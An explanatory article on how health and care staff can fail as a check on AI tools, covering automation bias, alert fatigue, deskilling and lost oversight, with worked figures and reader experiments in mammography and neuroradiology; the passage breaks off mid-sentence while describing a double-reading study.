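# How health and care staff can turn AI errors into patient harm: competence, distrust, over-trust and lost oversight

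## How people who work with AI can become a cause of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in health and care are programs that take in an image, a patient's record or a conversation and return a finding, a warning, a decision or a piece of text. Hospitals, clinics and care services usually have a trained person oversee the tool and assume that this person will notice when the output is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the clinician's job as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as "the final filter".

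Regulators also rely on the professional who reviews the tool's output. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that US law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis of the advice for themselves and need not rely mainly on it. In Britain, some tools that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review also fall outside device regulation, according to HTN's trade-press report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. If the professional misses a mistake made by one of these products, there is little else to stop it from reaching the patient.

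*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI tools and found that 121 reported favourable results, though few of them followed patients to see whether their health improved. Staff fail as a check on AI when they lack the competence to judge the tool, refuse to accept it, trust it too much, or work in a service where nobody oversees the tool any more.

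### Four jobs that AI does in care

Some tools mark findings on images, such as broken bones on X-rays. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, has assessed five fracture-detection products for urgent care. A nurse, practitioner or doctor looks at the X-ray alongside the software's result and decides whether to treat a fracture. A radiologist or reporting radiographer gives the definitive report, ideally before the patient goes home, but clinical experts told NICE that it can take days or weeks. Until then, treatment depends on the first reader's judgement. NICE cites an estimate that clinicians miss or diagnose late around 3% to 10% of fractures, so the first reader has good reason to want help but still has to read the whole image.

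Other tools scan patients' records and raise alerts. Strong and colleagues describe one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that ran inside an electronic record system. A nurse or doctor who receives an alert has to assess the patient and decide whether to start the sepsis protocol. Staff also have to keep watching patients who have no alert, without any on-screen reminder to do so.

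Tools can also sort cases and clear some of them. DERM, a skin-cancer tool from Skin Analytics, assesses magnified smartphone pictures that a nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes of a suspicious patch of skin. If DERM labels the patch benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to look out for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist examines the pictures and decides the next step. A service can add a "second read", as NICE describes, in which a professional reviews the tool's assessment. If the service runs DERM automatically instead, no specialist looks at the people the tool clears. Somebody then has to track the tool's accuracy across the whole service over time, rather than check each case it clears. NICE asks for this monitoring while Skin Analytics gathers further evidence.

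Ambient scribes capture a consultation and draft a note or letter from it, typically with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells health and care staff to check the notes every time and makes the user accountable for their accuracy. The user therefore has to remember the conversation well enough to notice both false statements and omissions in the draft.

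### Missed cases, false alarms and the human errors that follow

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test, tool or reader correctly identifies. In NHS data from 2020 to 2023 that NICE examined, DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer, so it passed about three of every 100 cancers as harmless. These errors are called false negatives. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone found 95% of cancers, a second read by a professional could raise the figure to around 98%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a test, tool or reader correctly clears. At two NHS trusts, DERM's specificity was between 70% and 73%, so it sent on more than a quarter of the lesions that were not cancer.

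A false negative causes harm when staff accept it, while repeated false alarms lead them to ignore the tool even when it is right. The effect of repeated false alarms is usually called alert fatigue, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026) attributes to frequent warnings of little value.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error that people make with a machine. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a mistaken warning. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that are unsafe together and no warning appears. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence, including one's own judgement.

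*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured omission and commission errors in an experiment with drug alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert for a dangerous order, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a condition without the software. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors overall, though the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions. The experiment predates today's AI tools, but the problem with omissions is general, because a prescriber who gets no warning has nothing to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which matters most for tools meant to identify normal cases.

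### One patient and four routes to the same injury

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined tool that screens patients for heart conditions. It works reliably for months, and then a malfunction makes it miss heart murmurs. Suppose that a 74-year-old man comes to a clinic that uses such a tool. A narrowed heart valve makes him breathless on the stairs and causes a murmur, but the tool's output is "normal". If the doctor listens, hears the murmur and orders an ultrasound scan, she has caught the error and the man gets treatment, but she could also miss the error.

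Staff who lack competence cannot tell when a tool is outside its limits. Schlicker and colleagues told participants in an experiment that a heart-sound tool had been trained on recordings from people aged 0 to 21. If the clinic's tool had been trained on similar recordings, its result for a man of 74 would deserve little weight, but a doctor who has never learned to ask about training data cannot know that. She hears nothing definite, takes "normal" as a reliable second opinion and sends him home. She lacks AI literacy, which means understanding a tool well enough to use it safely, including what it does, where it fails and how to question it. Tools already in use have similar limits; NICE wants a professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin, because the evidence comes mostly from white patients.

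Over-trust looks the same to an observer because the doctor again follows a wrong output, though this time she knows enough to reject it. She knows the tool's limits and hears a faint murmur, but the tool has been right for months, so she concludes that she must have misheard.

Lack of acceptance causes harm when staff dismiss a correct output. Suppose the malfunction has not yet happened and the tool correctly outputs "abnormal". The doctor has had several false alarms that week and dismisses the result without listening again, and the man goes home with the same untreated valve. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "technology bias" for such dismissal, which is also called under-reliance or algorithm aversion.

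Distrust is harder to recognise in practice than in a story. At the two NHS trusts mentioned above, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. The tool's sensitivity there was 96% to 100%, and only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so nearly all the patients the readers held back must have been free of it. This does not prove that the readers distrusted the tool, because some of those patients may have had other skin conditions that needed a specialist, and caution about cancer is reasonable. But each patient held back takes up specialist time that somebody else is waiting for.

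Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct and stop a tool, both in individual cases and across all cases. Loss of oversight is a fault in those arrangements. The clinic may have given the recordings to an assistant who only files the results. It may have cut the appointment so short that the doctor cannot listen. Or it may once have compared the tool's results with later scans and then stopped, perhaps because the grant that paid for the work ran out. Nobody is then in a position to notice the error, so the man goes home untreated, as does every other patient whose murmur the tool misses, until somebody sees the pattern.

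A doctor who sees patients one at a time is badly placed to notice that an AI tool has become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students 40 heart recordings to classify, with a tool whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only six reported unprompted that the tool had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. This was a laboratory task with no patient and no other clinical information, which might have helped participants notice the decline, but it also lacked the fatigue and time pressure of a clinic.

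### How one weakness produces another

Staff who understand AI poorly can end up either trusting it blindly or rejecting it. In responses to a British call for evidence, summarised by the charity Patient Safety Learning, healthcare professionals thought that a lack of AI-specific training raises the risk of automation bias. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it fits a pattern in the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, some of which suggest that junior doctors and non-specialists gain most from AI help and are also more prone to accept it uncritically. The same review found cases in which staff lost trust in a tool after encountering an error, even though it was performing within its expected range. A nurse who knows that a sensitivity of 95% means five misses in every 100 cases can put one miss in proportion, while a colleague who expected perfection may trust the tool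 completely until the first visible mistake and not at all afterwards.

Long reliance on AI can erode the skills that staff need to oversee it. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019), in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, asked whether radiographers' expertise would deteriorate if they saw only the images that an AI system selected for them. They also worried that, because developers train and test these systems against human readings, a decline in human skill could eventually make that standard less reliable for the next generation of tools. This loss of skill is called deskilling, or never-skilling in the case of trainees, who may never acquire the skill at all. In a review running to October 2025, Strong and colleagues still found that the included studies rarely raised deskilling and did not track it systematically over time.

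Self-doubt may weaken oversight sooner than lost skill does. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment classified each recording before they saw the tool's answer. As the tool got worse, their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in those first judgements fell, and it fell earlier than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the tool.

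### Where "staff error" begins

An incident form is more likely to record that a doctor failed to check an AI tool's output than why checking was hard. Services often buy these tools because they are short of specialists, and a second read needs those same specialists. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies. NICE also suggests that fracture software could help when staff are tired, distracted or working outside normal hours, but its mistakes are also most likely to get through in such conditions. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine is generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

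Scribes create a similar conflict. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that clinicians usually have to check the note after the consultation, when they must reconstruct the conversation from memory, often after several similar ones. Organisations adopt scribes to save time, so a slow and careful review starts to look like an obstacle. An administrator or another clinician who didn't hear the conversation may later have to sort out a contradiction in the note. NHS England asks for checks within a timeframe that allows a "meaningful review", and its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also tells organisations to train users and audit the notes. Preston and colleagues doubt that training and accountability can make up for a working day that leaves no time for the check.

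A system's design can hide what a person needs to notice. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco, and the autopilot compensated without alerting the pilots. They discovered the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled over and dived. Sujan and colleagues recount that US investigators gave the captain's failure to monitor his instruments as part of the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Both findings may be correct, but a cockpit alarm would have made his inattention matter much less. According to AHRQ, aviation later developed ways of reducing such errors through research, redesign and training.

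Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that a management rule requiring staff to document each time they override the AI may encourage over-reliance, because agreeing with the tool then takes less effort than disagreeing.

A doctor who hears a murmur and ignores it is still responsible. Thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed hold that responsibility remains with the clinician. But clinicians do not fully control the tools they use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) observes that a clinician often cannot inspect the training data, alter an update or detect alone that the tool's performance has drifted. It proposes making developers responsible for stating the tool's limits and validating updates, healthcare organisations for training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the individual patient's case. The National Commission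 into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the British government, similarly proposed in September that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's safety duties, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" (quoted by HTN) of what happens after a tool goes into use.

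## Why checking declines and what it costs

Most explanations of why staff stop checking come from research on factories and aircraft, where people supervised automatic machinery long before hospital staff did. This research belongs to a field called human factors, which studies how people work with equipment.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants where computers had taken over normal running. The operators still had to monitor whether the computer was working properly and step in when it wasn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

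People struggle to keep watching a system when little happens. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to look, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clinician could likewise tick a box to confirm having reviewed an AI result without taking it in.

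The ability to step in declines more slowly. Skills fade without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely needed. After a long time only monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore have become an inexperienced one by the time the computer fails, when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Consultants who trained before AI tools arrived are in the same position as those former manual operators, but trainees are not. Studies of endoscopists have since measured a loss of unaided skill.

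The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator cannot retrace the computer's calculations in the time available, so he can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is also a poor basis for accepting the computer's.

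The argument fits some health care jobs better than others. It fits a nurse who has to watch patients for whom a sepsis tool has raised no alert, or a manager who monitors an accuracy chart that hardly ever changes. The half-hour limit does not apply in any simple way to a radiographer who reads an X-ray beside the software's result, because the radiographer has an image to interpret. The checker's task is also not always impossible, because staff often have information that the tool lacks. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends sending a patient home for physiotherapy, although the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and inside. A nurse who has asked about the stairs can overrule the algorithm without being better at prediction.

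People learn to stop checking a tool that is rarely wrong, partly because almost every check confirms that the tool was right. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in ten of the healthy patients. It clears the other 8,920 people, ten of them wrongly, so a member of staff who rechecks the cleared cases will find, on average, one mistake in every 892. At two minutes a case, that is about 30 hours of work for each mistake. If she skips one check, almost certainly nothing happens. Even if she skips one that mattered, she may never hear about it, because the patient goes home and the disease comes to light months later, perhaps in another hospital. Skipping a check saves her time immediately, while any harm is rare, delayed and usually falls on someone else.

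Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no less prone to it than amateurs. Bainbridge rejected one possible remedy, making the machine fail more often so that people have errors to catch, because operators would then stop trusting it.

### Too much trust, too little, and both at once

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field four terms that it still uses. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is under-reliance, usually caused by frequent false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people around it, who are left with whatever the machine doesn't do. A hospital abuses automation in this sense if it buys image-reading software, shortens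 the reading session by a third and expects staff to check as carefully as before. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

They trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the condition is. In the example above, the tool correctly flags 90 patients and wrongly flags 990, so only one flag in twelve is right, even though the tool is correct for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A nurse would have to answer a dozen alerts to find one patient who needed her, which leads to alert fatigue. A designer who is afraid of missing cases will set the tool to flag even more patients.

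Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A nurse's beliefs about a tool shape her trust, which shapes what she intends to do, but she may trust a tool and still have no time to open it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. It should also have what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that large differences in a tool's ability produce correspondingly large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, few of the doctors and students reported unprompted that the tool had deteriorated, so their trust seems to have lacked specificity over time.

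Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a tool on how it has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these is fragile, which may be why some staff abandon a tool after its first visible mistake. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) treats rejecting a tool in this way and approving its outputs without checking them as two extremes of the same problem.

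Choosing sceptical staff may not stop them from approving AI output without checking it. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further research.

One person can also distrust a tool and depend on it at the same time. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between acting on a warning and relaxing when there is none. A nurse who is tired of false sepsis alerts may ignore them and still assume that a patient without an alert is fine. Alberdi and colleagues studied older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found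 signs of automation bias that could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

They also argue that "complacency" is too simple an explanation for omission errors, and describe other ways in which a conscientious reader can miss a cancer. In one case, she sees a moderately suspicious patch for which she might have recalled the woman if she had no software. Instead she waits to see whether the software marks it, and recalls the woman only if it does. In another case, the developer makes the software more sensitive, which usually produces more false marks. The reader feels obliged to explain each of them and has less time to search the rest of the image. In this second case she has not relied on the software, so fewer false marks or more time would help her, but a reminder to stay vigilant would not.

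### What a check costs the person who makes it

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, went back to the drug-alert experiment described earlier, in which 120 medical students prescribed for imaginary patients, and measured checking directly. The software included a drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that the alerts could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. When students opened the reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading it with the alert software off, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones.

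Fewer students looked up a dangerous drug when the software gave no warning about it than when they had no software, and those who did not look it up were more likely to prescribe it. Some students opened the reference that described the error and still missed it, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". This happened to 46% of participants with faulty software and 35% with no software. The researchers assigned the software conditions but not the amount of checking, so careless students may have both checked less and made more mistakes for other reasons. Lyell and colleagues still think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors.

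The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a tool when there is more to verify. Students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in complex cases (about 20%) than in simple ones (34%), but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the original report of the experiment, found that complexity had no effect on automation bias errors. An intermediate analysis found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than the others. They seem to have put in less effort rather than been overwhelmed. The results may well differ on a ward at the end of a night shift.

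The effort needed to check an output also depends on the kind of output. If a tool draws a box around a suspected fracture, the reader can look inside the box. If the tool finds no fracture, the reader can only check properly by reading the whole image, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A "normal" result therefore takes the most effort to verify and, when the condition is rare, is the least likely to be wrong. This may help explain why automation bias is reportedly strongest for such results.

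The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation from an LLM also makes people put less effort into thinking of alternatives, and can hide how uncertain the answer is. It describes an imagined trainee surgeon who receives a complex fracture's classification and a plan for fixing it before working out either. The trainee may become very good at verifying answers but never learn to produce them. This is a prediction, but it suggests that checking alone may not maintain the skill that checking requires.

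Explanations do not necessarily make AI output easier to check. According to Ahmed and colleagues, developers add detailed explanations so that clinicians can question the output, but these give overloaded clinicians more to read and push them back towards shortcuts. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the product has replaced the decision, even if the vendor sells it as support. AHRQ says the conflict between saving time and checking carefully, described earlier for scribes, also applies to AI tools more generally.

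### Mapping the causes and the barriers

A bowtie analysis is a diagram that safety engineers use to organise explanations of this kind. The unwanted event is at the knot, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The analyst draws barriers across the lines that connect them to the event. Barriers on the cause side should prevent the event, and those on the consequence side should limit the damage.

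In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024) drew up a bowtie diagram of automation bias in AI tools that advise clinicians. They propose measures to prevent it while developers are designing the model, and to mitigate it after a service starts using the model. They conclude that technical improvements, regulation and cooperation between developers and clinicians have to be combined, and they leave future research to test how well these measures work.

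In the diagram for the clinic with the heart-sound tool, a long run of correct results would be one of the causes. A barrier on that side might be a rule that the doctor records what she hears before she sees the tool's answer. On the other side, the consequence is a man with an untreated valve, and the clinic could guard against it by comparing a sample of cleared patients with their later scans. The recording rule depends on the same doctor whose attention is in doubt. Comparing scans works even if she has stopped listening, though it may come too late for the first few patients. The diagram shows where each barrier belongs but not how many patients it would save, and a clinic needs an estimate of that before paying for one.

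### Counting the missed patients

Strigini and colleagues at City University in London had already written down the necessary formula for software that helps people to read mammograms. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the cases that a reader misses into those that the software had found and those that it had also missed. For 100 patients with a disease, this gives

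missed cases = 100 × [(1 − s)(1 − h) + s·d]

Here s is the tool's sensitivity, h is the share of its misses that staff catch, and d is the share of its correct flags that staff dismiss. The first part of the sum counts patients whom both the tool and the staff miss, and the second counts those whom the tool finds but the staff send home.

Of the same 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Staff working alone find 80 of them and the tool finds 90, so s is 0.9. If staff check every case as well as they would without the tool and accept all its correct flags, they catch eight of its ten misses and two patients go undiagnosed. The other rows of the table change one or two of these numbers.

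| Situation | s | h | d | Missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, no tool | – | – | – | 20 |
| Good tool, independent checking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Good tool, weaker checking | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Good tool, nobody checks | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Good tool, staff ignore it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Poor tool, independent checking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Poor tool, nobody checks | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

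Over-relying on a good tool can still be better than having no tool. Even if nobody checks its results, ten patients go undiagnosed instead of 20, so a service that responded to automation bias by switching the tool off would double the number of missed cases. But if staff had checked, they could have found eight of those ten. With the poor tool, not checking leaves 40 patients undiagnosed, twice as many as staff would miss alone, so staff must catch at least half of its misses just to do as well as they did without it. Whether over-reliance is worse than having no tool, or only wastes some of the tool's benefit, therefore depends on the tool's sensitivity among the service's own patients, which may differ from the advertised figure.

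When staff ignore the tool, d is 0.2 because they dismiss its flags for the same fifth of patients they would have missed anyway. Buying a better tool would not help, because 20 patients would go undiagnosed even if its sensitivity were perfect. Strigini and colleagues conclude more generally that the reader's failures on cases the machine gets right set a minimum overall failure rate, which no improvement in the machine can lower.

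The values of h and d can also change when the tool does. Suppose an update raises s from 0.9 to 0.95, and staff notice the improvement and relax until h falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The number of missed cases rises from two to three, even though the tool itself misses half as many. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive like this, but they doubt it would happen in breast screening, because cancers are so rare that readers may never see enough of the software's misses to notice an improvement. Experiments with image readers have since measured how far sensitivity falls when AI misses a cancer.

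### False alarms and cases that are hard for everyone

The formula counts only patients who have the disease. If a tool flagged all 10,000 people and staff accepted every flag, sensitivity would be 100% and the formula would give zero missed cases, but 9,900 healthy people would go for further tests. Even the tool in the example sends 990 healthy people for further tests, and the table leaves out the anxiety, procedures and staff time this involves. False alarms can also raise d through alert fatigue. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on warning systems, cites work from 1985 suggesting that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the rate of false alarms is fairly low.

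The table also assumes that the patients the tool misses are no harder for staff to diagnose than other patients. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 patients are obvious cases, which staff always find, and 20 are obscure ones, which they never find. If the tool's ten misses are all obscure cases, even a careful independent check will catch none of them, and ten patients will go undiagnosed instead of two. If the ten are all obvious cases, staff will catch every one. The tool's sensitivity is 90% and the staff's is 80% in both scenarios, so a hospital cannot work out from these two figures alone how many patients it will miss.

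Strigini and colleagues show what this means for developers with an invented but realistic example. Nine out of ten cancers are easy to detect and one is difficult, and the reader and the software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on the easy cases to a tenth of their original number lowers that figure only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers whatever the software does. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer, because readers depend on the software more in those cases.

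## Experiments in which image readers get wrong AI advice

To measure how wrong AI output affects a reader, researchers need to know how the same reader would have judged the image without it. They usually show radiologists one set of images twice, once with the AI output and once without, and leave several weeks between the sessions so that the readers forget the cases. The right answers come from biopsies, years of follow-up or a panel of senior specialists. Researchers also make sure the set contains enough AI mistakes to study. Some run a real product on many images and pick out those it got wrong, while others write the wrong output themselves and tell the readers it comes from a machine.

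### Mammograms with false suggestions

In an early landmark experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An imitation AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

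| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and the radiologists never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade site Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, part of the gap would have been there anyway. The direction of the mistakes does suggest that the system influenced the radiologists. When it proposed too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists were significantly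 more likely than the other two groups to follow it. The radiologists did not copy every suggestion, since they gave a wrong grade to about one mammogram in five even when the system suggested the right one.

A smaller experiment included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms unaided and then, at least a month later, with AI output. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The research index Human-AI Coevolution reports a rate of automation bias in the altered cases of 36.1% overall and 41.7% for the two least experienced readers. These rates are well below what the table might suggest, but a slightly wrong grade still swayed the radiologists about one time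 in three.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied a commercial product's real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit that marks suspicious areas. Forty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed it in 14 of them.

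On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone, but only five or six when the software was on and had marked nothing useful. These percentages directly measure h, the share of a tool's misses that staff catch, in the formula given earlier. If a tool finds 90 of every 100 cancers and staff accept all its correct flags, a fall in h from 0.71 to 0.39 would raise the number of undiagnosed patients from about three to about six.

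The false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers' median specificity for the 14 healthy women the software had wrongly marked rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three false prompts.

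Both results could have arisen because readers were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the software's effect from anything else that changed between rounds. However, according to a passage from the researchers' paper quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the readers' eye movements differed between rounds only when the software was wrong, which counts against a general change.

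Cameras recorded where the readers looked. On cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) a second with the software and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, each fixation was slightly shorter. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the software failed to mark the right area. The breast radiologist Pesapane goes further in an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, and says that the eye-tracking data explain the mechanism.

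That seems too strong. The difference is one fewer fixation every 33 seconds, and readers typically spent about 25 seconds on a mammogram with no prompts. One missed glance could matter if it would have landed on the tumour, but it can hardly explain why a typical reader found about half as many cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it, much like the students in the drug-alert experiment who opened the right reference page and still missed the error.

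Other eye-tracking experiments show that AI prompts can also help, and that their effect on a reader's search varies. Hall (2025) reported on 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without a different product. With it, they were 4% better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, on a combined measure of accuracy, and spent more time looking at the lesions. According to Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the radiologists also looked at less of the breast overall. Concentrating on the areas the software marks is efficient if they include the cancer, but readers risk missing a cancer elsewhere.

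In their own pilot study, Matsumoto and colleagues found that radiologists searched more widely instead. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI tool. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they took 4.9 seconds longer and looked at more of the lungs. On 12 other X-rays, there was a lesion but no boxes. One radiologist found eight of these lesions unaided but only two with the supposed AI help, while the other two found slightly more with it. The radiologist who found fewer had five years' experience, compared with 11 years and one year for the others, and was by far the fastest reader. Three readers are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital that looked only at its department's average could easily overlook one radiologist who did much worse with AI help.

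### False alarms and experience

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how false alarms affect radiologists reading brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can kill or disable if it bursts. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software. The software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm on ten of the scans. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original images.

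The three least experienced readers had spent no more than a year in neuroradiology. Without the software, they were certain in 19 of their 30 ratings that the falsely marked places showed no aneurysm. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places, up from nine. Three specialist neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software. The middle group shifted slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

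The inexperienced readers also gained most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. But the experiment did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, which is the main danger of relying on its marks. The results do suggest that a hospital would lose some improvement in detection if it kept such software from trainees.

Experience does not always make people less likely to follow AI advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review covering many clinical fields, found 11 studies that compared how experts and novices acted on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often in four of the studies, and the other seven showed no clear relationship between expertise and following the advice.

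Experience may help mainly when the software has marked something for the reader to judge. A specialist who has seen thousands of harmless loops in blood vessels can dismiss a box around one. If the software has marked nothing, her knowledge can't help until she looks in the right place and takes what she sees seriously. The NHS readers fit this explanation, since they dealt well with false prompts but missed many of the unmarked cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, noted the same contrast in an editorial quoted by Hall. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, though, experience gave only partial protection even when there was a suggestion to judge, and very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

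Some experienced readers may act on a false alarm without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up the software's marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Training them to recognise false marks would not change that decision.

### Readers who overrule the machine

In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used this arrangement to compare how readers respond to wrong opinions from AI and from colleagues. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks came at random from either a commercial AI tool or one of five other radiologists, and all the marks looked alike. The second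 readers knew the source of the marks in half of the cases.

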